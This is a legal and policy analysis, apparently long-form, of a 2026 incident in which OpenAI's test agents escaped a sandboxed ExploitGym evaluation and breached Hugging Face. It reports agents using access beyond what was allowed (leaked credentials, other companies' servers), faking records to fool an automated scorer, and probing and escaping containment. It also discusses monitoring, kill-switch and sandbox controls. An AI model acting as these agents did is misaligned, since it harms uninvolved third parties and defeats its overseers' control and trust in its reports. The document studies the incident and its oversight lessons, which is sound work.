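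### OpenAI's statements from 21 July to 5 August

OpenAI announced its role one day after working it out, which was quick for a company still investigating. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, admitted that an unreleased model was also involved and said it had reduced the safeguards on both. But the post gave a flattering picture of earlier events. It described OpenAI's tests as running in "a highly isolated environment" and did not mention the June alert or that OpenAI's responders had found the same package server compromised on 5 July. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

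The company was slow to add to this. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dodged journalists' questions at a round table on 23 July. Two days later, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. When Hugging Face published its 23-page account at the end of July, OpenAI's contribution under its own name was a seven-bullet update, Fortune (2026) noted. The update did correct the misleading label "pre-release model".

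OpenAI's public reply to the attorneys general added nothing of substance. It offered them a technical report that the company had already promised, on 24 July, to publish "for everyone". In the remarks that The Next Web reported, OpenAI's spokesperson didn't dispute any allegation or say whether the company had preserved its records or would stop the tests.

Two days after the letter, two OpenAI researchers gave a fuller account at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. They traced the trouble to May, described the first message board and the July outage, and showed slides of the agents' reasoning. They also said OpenAI had believed the problem was fixed when it resumed work. OpenAI had not previously disclosed that its agents were exploiting its systems well before the breach. This disclosure supported the claim of earlier warnings better than anything the officials had cited.

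A conference talk is an awkward way to disclose these details. Fortune pointed out that companies usually publish them in a blog post or written report, and that OpenAI gave the talk because the organisers asked. Reporters came away with different versions. Fortune wrote that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, two days before the date in OpenAI's later report. It also wrote that OpenAI "discovered its models' messages" in early July, which is hard to reconcile with the company's later statement that the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the board. A recording of the talk is online and would be a better source for an investigator than the press accounts.

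### The report of 26 August

The technical report is by far OpenAI's most useful statement, and it would be difficult to write a detailed subpoena without it. It ends with a table of about 70 dated events, most timed to the minute, and contains admissions that no outsider could have obtained by August, such as the one about the 27 June alert.

OpenAI's public account gives much more detail about the agents than about the people supervising them. Its closing table lists individual web requests but omits what staff saw in late May and the alert of 27 June, both of which appear only in the text. OpenAI doesn't identify the "internal team" that noticed the message board or explain what that team did next. It says a separate review of how it handles such incidents is continuing.

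Some of the framing is also hard to reconcile with the contents. OpenAI says in one section heading that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". Elsewhere it attributes the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", beginning with the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and Wijk and colleagues estimated the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI's charts also show that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. This behaviour was neither rare nor sudden, though OpenAI found it only in retrospect.

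Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticised the 37-page document for omitting the instructions OpenAI had given the agents, the agents' messages that the researchers had shown on stage, and any code, which Hugging Face's shorter account did include. The report does lack those messages, but OpenAI's blog post from the same day quotes a dozen or more messages and pieces of reasoning. The reviewers also described some of the instructions. They reported that the agents were told to use only one specified weakness, and that any other approach would count as a failure. This helps OpenAI, because it means the agents knew they were breaking the rules of the test, but it doesn't show whether anyone had told them to stay off other companies' systems.

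### The terms of METR and Redwood's review

OpenAI and the reviewers agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, would answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct. That question is reasonable, but its answer was likely to take some of the blame off the model.

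The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. After the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, for two days each time. They could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000.

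OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July. It told the reviewers that it chose the start date because an agent first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the end date because no meaningful attack on Hugging Face came later. Those limits are sensible for a study of the Hugging Face attack, but they excluded the May warning and the events of 19 July. For the days between 26 June and the rebuild, the reviewers had to accept OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. The terms also left out matters that an attorney general would care about, including how well OpenAI had investigated itself and whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

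OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published review, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. It used this power mainly to protect what it considered trade secrets. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context on how it had trained and used the research model. As a safeguard, the reviewers negotiated a statement at the top of the review on whether OpenAI had cut anything important without acknowledgement, and the published statement says it had not.

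A subtler limit was the reviewers' interest in being invited again. They wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their conduct might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders. These concerns affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response.

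### How open OpenAI has been

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations of this kind, and there is a good case for that. OpenAI gave people it didn't control more than a thousand unredacted transcripts within weeks of the breach, and let them publish 91 pages that contradict its account of the agents' motive. It had no obvious legal duty to do either. Many of the facts that now count against the company are public only because it published them.

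Congressman Casar was much less impressed, arguing that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of access were no substitute for releasing the logs. He also listed questions that OpenAI had not answered in its 31 August reply, including how often its models had reached the internet without permission, what happened to the credentials and data they took, and how OpenAI had rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for dangerous capabilities. Most of these could be answered with a number, a date or a name, which OpenAI should be able to find in its own records.

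Casar overstated two points. He wrote that OpenAI let evaluations continue after each warning, but the reviewers report that it paused some of them after 5 July. He also accused the agents of faking records "to avoid detection", without mentioning that in every case the reviewers saw, the fakes were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Neither mistake weakens the complaint about what OpenAI hadn't disclosed.

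Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In July the company had written of only "a small number of cases" in which models used exposed credentials on other services. The two descriptions cover different kinds of conduct, so the later one doesn't prove the earlier one false. But most of the 19 cases had already happened when the attorneys general wrote, and they make it harder to call the Hugging Face breach an outlier. Nineteen is a minimum, because it counts only the cases that OpenAI both found and chose to publish.

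## Protecting employees who report and stopping the tests

None of the OpenAI staff who saw warning signs before the breach are publicly known to have told a regulator. Anyone who considered it would have had to work out whether the law protected them. For most of OpenAI's staff, that depends on California employment law, which none of the fifteen attorneys general can enforce. Their demand that OpenAI not punish employees who report therefore adds no protection beyond what existing laws provide.

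### What California's laws protect

The older of California's two relevant laws, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. They can report it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. The law doesn't cover warnings about something dangerous but legal.

California enacted the newer law, SB 53, in September 2025 for companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only publicly known "large frontier developer", the class with the heaviest duties. Under the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a company covered by the law may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting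 from a "catastrophic risk". The employee must report the danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

Both defined terms are narrow. In the definitions reproduced by FindLaw, a covered employee is one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this might include everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to the bill had narrowed eligibility. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

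An employee who wanted the ExploitGym run stopped on 27 June would have struggled to meet that definition. The type of incident fits well, since the definition covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But the employee would have needed reasonable grounds to foresee a billion dollars of damage from agents that were scanning OpenAI's own network. Section 1102.5 wouldn't obviously have helped either, because it is hard to name a law that had been broken.

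An employee who reported the events of 26 May would have had a better case. Agents had used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials that day, and computer-crime laws generally forbid unauthorized access. The employee would have needed only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, not proof of one.

Employees also have some protection if they think OpenAI has misled the public. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Section 1102.5 protects all employees who report a breach of that rule, not just covered ones. For example, an engineer who knew about the earlier compromises of the package server, and who read on 21 July that OpenAI's tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", could have reported that phrase to the state. OpenAI might answer that it wasn't a statement about catastrophic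 risk.

The officials' demand covers more situations than these laws do:

| Report | California's two laws | The officials' demand |
|---|---|---|
| A safety employee warns a federal agency of a catastrophic risk | Protected | Covered |
| Any employee under a California contract tells a manager that OpenAI broke the law | Protected | Covered |
| An engineer warns a manager about a legal test that could cause smaller harms | Probably not protected | Covered, as "harmful" activity |
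| A contractor reports any of these | Probably not protected | Probably covered, since the demand refers to "personnel" |
| An outside tester reports any of these | Not protected | Probably not covered |
| An employee tells a journalist | Not protected by these provisions | Unclear |

The gap in protection for contractors and outside testers matters because AI companies often use them to attack models before release, so they may see a dangerous test before most employees do.

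SB 53 might not protect a covered employee who warns the officials who wrote the letter, such as Brenna Bird, of a catastrophic risk. The law refers to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute almost certainly means California's. Reporting a violation of law to Bird would be safer, because section 1102.5 refers more generally to "a government or law enforcement agency", but the employee would be wise to tell California's office too.

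### Federal law and Grassley's bill

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only if they work for the government. Laws covering private-sector employees generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, passed after financial scandals, might protect an employee who told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had misled investors about safety. They probably wouldn't protect one who reported only that a sandbox was insecure.

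In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) considered whether these rules would protect an employee who had spotted the risk of the Hugging Face breach beforehand and told a government body. They concluded that this was "unclear". They wrote that most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and that New York's is the exception. An OpenAI employee in New York may therefore be better protected than a colleague in San Francisco who reports the same thing.

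The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would close much of this gap. Chuck Grassley, a Republican who represents Bird's state of Iowa, introduced it on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. It also covers reports of "AI security vulnerabilities", which seems to include a sandbox that agents can escape from. The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee the day Grassley introduced it. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists six cosponsors from both parties but no later action.

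In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. It was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August, so nobody at OpenAI could have relied on it when the attorneys general sent their letter.

### What OpenAI would have to do for its staff

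SB 53 already requires OpenAI to tell covered employees about their rights. OpenAI can do this by keeping a notice posted in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or by sending each covered employee a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. Greenberg Traurig (2025), a law firm, advises employers that the yearly notice is mandatory and must go to all employees, which is stricter than the statute. Following that advice is still sensible here, because the officials' demand isn't limited to covered employees. A separate notice about the breach, sent to employees and contractors soon after 3 August, would be good evidence that OpenAI had taken the demand seriously.

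The company must also give covered employees an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and responses at least every quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. To meet the officials' broader demand, OpenAI would have to open this channel to people with concerns about smaller or less certain harms. It would also have to keep the reports under its legal hold without trying to identify the senders. That may become harder now that Alabama has asked for the names of staff who raised concerns.

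Covered employees can use an anonymous reporting channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they also had reasonable cause for the belief. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53. OpenAI could fix this by promising in writing to protect everyone who reports in good faith.

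Retaliation is difficult to prove because employers rarely admit to it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. An outsider can't tell which account is right. SB 53 makes such disputes somewhat easier for the employee, because once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

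Someone checking OpenAI's compliance could compare the dates of staff complaints with later dismissals, demotions and loss of access. They would need to interpret transfers carefully, because OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment work after the breach. Most of these moves were presumably not retaliatory, but one that took a critic off the evaluations team would deserve a closer look.

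OpenAI would also need to check its contracts. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a former employee who signed an old agreement may not know what it still forbids. OpenAI could send current and former staff, and contractors, a short letter confirming that no agreement prevents them from talking to any of the fifteen offices.

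California can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for a whistleblower violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, since an employee can win damages and legal fees. Early in the case, a judge can also order the employer to stop retaliating, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

OpenAI's technical report on the breach says very little about any of this. Its plan of action covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The closest it comes to the officials' demand is a promise to handle "employee detection of misaligned behavior" properly. That should help employees' concerns reach the right team, but it doesn't protect employees who raise them.

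### What OpenAI stopped and what it restarted

The request to halt testing covers only "internal" evaluations of "advanced exploitation", and the Iowa Attorney General's Office tied its warning to whether OpenAI can run them "in a controlled and responsible way". Under the request, OpenAI can still test whether a model gives bad medical advice or helps with biological weapons. It can also keep training models, although agents had also tried to escape during training.

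OpenAI had begun shutting down ExploitGym two weeks before the letter. On 20 July staff blocked the evaluation from starting and removed it from the company's index of evaluations. On 23 July the internal version was still disabled, and OpenAI had not automatically cleared even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume. OpenAI says it decides on each workload separately, with conditions on network access, instructions and monitoring.

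It is less clear whether OpenAI stopped the tests, partly because press reports mix up training and testing. Techzine's *OpenAI slows down AI development after 'Hugging Face' incident*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI suspended model evaluations for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks, and that the largest planned runs were still on hold on 18 August while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's post of 26 August supports Fortune's account, since it describes a pause in reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards models for completing tasks. The pause therefore isn't good evidence that OpenAI had stopped the tests the officials objected to.

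There is better evidence that OpenAI had resumed some of the tests. Its August report describes an evaluation, created after the incident, that measures how often a model tries to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The company compared results under different instructions and software. To do that, it probably had to give models ExploitGym tasks again, perhaps in a simulated network. OpenAI doesn't say when or where it ran these experiments.

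OpenAI also tested its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August, four days after the letter, that the company would slow Astra's development but increase testing. By 1 September it had run more evaluations. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It rated this capability "Critical", a level it had never given a model before.

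Reaching that conclusion would be difficult without asking a model to carry out advanced attacks. Outside testers might have run the new evaluations, in which case the officials' request wouldn't cover them, but OpenAI doesn't attribute the evaluations to anyone else. On this evidence, the company switched off the particular test that caused the breach but probably didn't stop all internal tests of that kind. The officials had asked it to stop them all, though it had no legal duty to do so.

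### The case for a halt

The main argument for a halt is that the people who bore the risk had not agreed to it. Neither Hugging Face nor the users whose credentials the agents found online were participants in OpenAI's test. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought OpenAI was lucky that the agents had hit another AI company and not ordinary people. "You have to be able to contain it," he told Scientific American in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*.

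OpenAI had also shown that it couldn't reliably judge when the danger was over, since agents reached the internet within about a day after it restarted the tests in July. Supporters of a halt can reasonably ask for more than the company's assurance that the problem is now fixed.

Similar failures at other companies make it harder to blame the Hugging Face breach on bad luck. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes incidents at Anthropic and Meta. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had misconfigured the environment, and the model used the resulting internet access to hack a third party. The Meta case also reveals a weakness in the officials' request. A halt that applies only to internal tests would let OpenAI send the same work to an outside firm, which might not contain it any better.

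### The case against a halt

Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta before co-founding the start-up Abundant Security, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had been doing it for years. But he suggested that the company should have cut its test environment off from the rest of the world. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, called letting the agent get that far "probably slightly reckless in some ways".

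A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding how tightly to guard it. OpenAI's rating of Astra, for example, triggered stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. If a company instead assumed that every new model was dangerous and applied the strictest safeguards to all of them, that would be safer for a while, but the company still wouldn't know whether those safeguards could stop the attacks a model was capable of.

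Safety laws depend on such tests too. AGORA's *California SB 53* explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to assess those risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments every quarter. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as one of the dangers, and an assessment without any attack tests would be mostly guesswork. A short halt wouldn't put OpenAI in breach of SB 53, especially if the company delayed new models as well. An open-ended halt while training continued would be much worse, because the models would keep improving while nobody measured how dangerous they had become.

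Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that ExploitGym and other benchmarks had already indicated that frontier models could carry out an attack like this one with their safeguards off. The tests had therefore provided a warning, but OpenAI had access to it too and should have assumed that the models it was testing might be able to break out.

The case for pausing ExploitGym until OpenAI had rebuilt its sandboxes is very strong, but the case for stopping all such tests indefinitely is weak. OpenAI's critics and defenders agree on more than the word "halt" suggests, because most of the experts' complaints concern containment and monitoring, which OpenAI could have improved without making the test less accurate. Software that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts someone would not have distorted the results the way filters that block hacking would.

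### What "controlled and responsible" could mean

The fifteen officials haven't defined the phrase, and SB 53 doesn't define it either, because it mostly requires developers to write and follow their own safety protocols. Congress hadn't settled the matter by late August. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to a federal AI bill in response to the breach. Any evidence OpenAI offers would therefore have to be convincing on its merits.

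OpenAI could start with isolation. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so one failure shouldn't be enough for a model to escape. A diagram of this setup wouldn't prove much, since OpenAI had also "tested and validated" the old sandbox. Better evidence would be dated results from a serious attempt to break out, using a model at least as capable as the one due for testing. OpenAI would have to repeat the attempt whenever the system changed. Its plan to have its own models attack the system continuously is a good idea, but anyone applying the halt request literally could object that these attacks are also internal tests of advanced exploitation.

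Complete isolation doesn't suit every test. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. A sensible standard would allow such access only with closer supervision and firm limits on what the agents could reach.

OpenAI's clearest commitment is on monitoring. It now requires software to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during evaluations that involve tools. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the agents could keep running for an hour after the flag.

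A one-hour response might have limited the damage at Hugging Face, where agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. It wouldn't have prevented all the damage, because on 11 July agents posted working credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC. A state could reasonably ask OpenAI to pause the riskiest tests automatically and investigate afterwards. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, but it hadn't finished by 26 August.

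Someone also needs clear authority to stop a run. On 27 June the on-call staff knew that agents were misusing the package server, but the run continued. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop an evaluation and who can approve restarting it. Those rules would be useful evidence, as would records of drills in which a responder tried to stop a large evaluation and succeeded. When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing the tools to stop evaluations across all its systems.

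Outside review is the weakest part of what OpenAI has offered so far. METR and Redwood Research left OpenAI's safeguards out of their review, and the Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether those safeguards are adequate, is made up of the company's own safety leaders. A state would have more reason to trust a security firm that could attack the new sandbox, read the monitoring logs and publish its conclusions without OpenAI's approval.

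Good behaviour by a newer model shouldn't count for much here, because the sandbox has to contain the model even when it behaves badly. OpenAI cautioned in a note added on 9 September to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

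## The laws the states could use against OpenAI

The fifteen attorneys general, including Iowa's, wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law". They mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes but named none. A lawsuit would have to name a statute and show that the facts meet each of its requirements. That could be difficult under consumer law, which mostly covers sales, because the breach came out of an internal test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat who hadn't signed the letter, sued OpenAI anyway in November, so the fifteen now have a case to learn from.

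### What Iowa and Alabama would have to prove

Iowa's consumer fraud law, section 714.16 of the Iowa Code, forbids deception and unfair practices connected with selling or advertising goods or services. A practice is deceptive if it tends to mislead a substantial number of consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial, unavoidable injury that its benefits don't outweigh.

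Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, would not have to show that anyone had believed OpenAI or lost money. To win an injunction or refunds, she would not usually have to prove that the company knew its claims were false either. But if she accused OpenAI of leaving something out, she would have to prove that the company meant people to rely on the omission.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) has named the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the main law in its own investigation. The Act lists specific banned practices, such as claiming that a service has qualities it lacks, and ends with a catch-all for any other "unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive" act in trade. The catch-all doesn't mention unfairness, so Alabama would probably have to argue that the tests were unconscionable, which is harder to prove than unfairness. Alabama's courts have also tended to require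 proof that a defendant knew its statement was false.

| | Iowa | Alabama | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Tends to mislead a substantial number of consumers about a material fact | A listed misstatement, or another misleading act in trade | Likely to deceive the public |
| Unfairness | Substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits don't outweigh | Only if unconscionable | Courts use several tests, one of them close to Iowa's |
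| Top penalty per violation | $40,000 | $2,000, if wilful | $2,500 |
| Other remedies | Injunction, refunds, giving up gains | Injunction, refunds | Injunction, refunds |

The total penalty under these maximums depends on how a judge counts violations. Iowa can't count the same conduct twice merely because it reached a second person, so one misleading web page that thousands of Iowans read might be a single violation. California judges have allowed higher counts. In 2022 an appeals court there upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each violation. Iowa's penalty would have little effect on OpenAI, but a court order to change its practices might have more.

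### Which promises could have misled consumers

A state needs a statement connected with something OpenAI sold, such as ChatGPT. The most useful statements would be ones customers could have read before paying. In California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that its safeguards included robust monitoring and sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout.

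OpenAI has since admitted that the software it uses to read agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations. Whether that makes an earlier promise false depends on the promise's exact wording. OpenAI did monitor many training runs, so "we monitor our models" was true of those, even though "we monitor all our tests" would have been false. Courts also tend to dismiss vague claims, such as a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously, as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on.

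OpenAI's statements after the breach are more specific. On 21 July it described its tests as running in "a highly isolated environment", two weeks after its staff had found that agents had taken over the package server in that environment. But the phrase appeared in a post announcing that the agents had escaped, so it is unlikely to have persuaded a reader to sign up for ChatGPT. Bird could answer that Iowa's definition of advertising includes indirect attempts to win business, and that OpenAI wrote the post partly to keep its customers, but that argument is a weak basis for a case.

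The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could buy, but the agents ran on a version with reduced safeguards. The breach therefore doesn't disprove what OpenAI told customers about the version they used.

A state would also have to show that the promises mattered to buyers. Someone who uses ChatGPT for homework probably doesn't care how OpenAI isolates its hacking tests. A business that lets OpenAI's agents work on its computers might care a great deal, but Alabama's Act defines a consumer as a person buying for personal, family or household use. Sales material in which OpenAI advertised its testing as careful would help any of the fifteen states.

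Florida's suit over ChatGPT avoids most of this because it concerns a product that people used. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four counts of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two each of negligence and product liability, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida wants up to $10,000 per violation. Florida could ask the court for permission to add the breach to this suit, which already involves a product and a set of marketing claims.

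### Whether the tests themselves were unfair

A state can bring an unfairness claim without proving that OpenAI made a false statement. Such a claim fits the breach well in one respect, because the victims had no say in the test and could not have avoided the injury.

OpenAI would argue that attack tests benefit everyone by revealing what a model can do before its release. That is true of the tests in general, but a judge should compare the test OpenAI ran with the same test under proper monitoring, which would have kept nearly all of the benefit.

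The claim is weaker on who was injured. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted, in *FTC v. Wyndham*, that a hotel chain's poor data security could be an unfair practice after hackers stole its guests' payment details. But those guests were Wyndham's customers, while most of the agents' victims had no relevant connection to OpenAI. Iowa's law also requires a link to a sale or advertisement.

A state that won its case would still need to request a precise order. In 2018, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama and Florida threw out a Federal Trade Commission order against the laboratory LabMD because its requirement to keep data reasonably secure was too vague to enforce. An order to run tests "in a controlled and responsible way", as the letter puts it, would be open to the same objection. It would be much easier to enforce a requirement to keep monitoring software running during every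 cybersecurity evaluation.

### Whose data the agents reached

The two companies' accounts, taken together, show that the agents got into systems belonging to several groups of people.

| Whose | What the agents reached |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Dozens of servers, many credentials and four private code repositories |
| Holders of leaked Hugging Face credentials | 14 working credentials, which an agent found in a public dataset |
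| The developers of CyberGym, a similar test | A 731-megabyte private file and, apparently, their application on Modal |
| A customer of Organization 1 | A storage account |
| Two other account holders | Read-only access, on services OpenAI hasn't named |
| OpenAI | 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, on 19 July |

OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data.

Every US state has a breach-notification law, which sets out when companies must tell people that someone has obtained their personal information. These laws generally cover a name combined with something a thief could use, such as a Social Security number or bank details. California's also covers a user name or email address together with a password. An access token, which developers use on Hugging Face, can open an account as a password does, but it doesn't clearly fit that wording. Source code seldom contains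 personal details such as bank account numbers. The known thefts therefore probably did not trigger these laws, unless one of the servers or repositories also held personal records.

If one did, the duty to notify would fall mainly on the company that owned or licensed the data. Hugging Face would have had to tell its users, and a company storing data for someone else would normally have had to tell the data's owner. Alabama treats a failure to notify as an unlawful trade practice, with penalties of up to $500,000 per breach for a knowing violation.

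Legislators did not write these laws to cover an intruder, which was the position OpenAI was in. It would have had its own duty to notify people only for data it held, for example if the agents had reached its employees' records on 19 July. This leaves a gap, because the company with the best record of what the agents took had no clear statutory duty to tell the people they took it from.

By 30 September, OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sent them when its models had bypassed someone's security controls, might have disrupted a service or had otherwise harmed a third party's website. None of those criteria depends on personal information, so the notices don't show that a breach-notification law applied. They also cover incidents other than the one at Hugging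 Face.

Several of the fifteen states, including Iowa, Texas and Utah, have broader privacy laws that require companies to protect the personal data they control. A state could argue that OpenAI came to control whatever personal data its agents copied. But those laws mainly cover how companies look after data, and the complaint would be that OpenAI's agents took it. Iowa also gives a company 90 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. OpenAI could use that time to delete the data, if its duty to preserve evidence allows.

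The later incidents may support a better privacy case. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reports that some of the cases in Bonta's suit involved personally identifiable information. Bonta also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases of sensitive health information. If the personal information belonged to Americans, the attorneys general of their states would have a much stronger claim than they have over the Hugging Face breach.

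### Harm at home and power over conduct elsewhere

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face is headquartered in any of the fifteen states. Bird doesn't have to show that an Iowan lost money, but a judge will want to know how the case is connected to Iowa.

OpenAI's incident notices are the obvious place to look for links to particular states. Bird could ask which of the 100 organisations are in Iowa, and Hugging Face could say how many Iowans' accounts or credentials the agents touched. Not all the incidents already reported help the states that signed. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate suit by four nonprofits against five AI developers, mentions an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. New Mexico didn't sign the letter. Pennsylvania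 did, but Anthropic's model sent the false report.

A court also needs jurisdiction, meaning legal power over the defendant. When a company is based in another state, the US Constitution generally requires that the lawsuit arise from or relate to the company's business in the state where it is sued. The Supreme Court read this requirement fairly broadly in 2021. It let the family of a Montana crash victim sue Ford in Montana, even though Ford had originally sold the car in another state, because Ford heavily marketed and serviced the same model in Montana.

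OpenAI sells ChatGPT in all fifteen states, so a claim that it misled their residents about ChatGPT should pass that test. A claim about the research model is weaker because OpenAI did not market that model anywhere. Similarly, an Iowa judge could readily order OpenAI to change what it tells Iowans, but would have more trouble telling a San Francisco company how to run its research computers.

### Proving that somebody intended a hack

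Computer-crime laws would be the hardest to use, even though they seem the natural choice for a hack. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and victims such as Hugging Face can sometimes sue under it. Iowa's version requires that the person knowingly access the computer. Nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew during the breach that the company's agents were inside Hugging Face.

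Prosecutors usually prove a company's intent through its employees, whose knowledge and acts at work can count as the company's own. An AI agent isn't an employee, and US courts haven't settled whether a model's written reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized", which would be close to a confession if a human hacker had written it. A defence lawyer would call it the output of a program. That argument has some merit, but the law already holds businesses to contracts that their software makes without human review.

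Prosecutors could try a more conventional theory, wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing something if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. The staff who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June knew that agents were misusing the package server, but that is very different from believing that the agents would break into another company. Letting the run continue looks careless, and carelessness isn't enough for these crimes.

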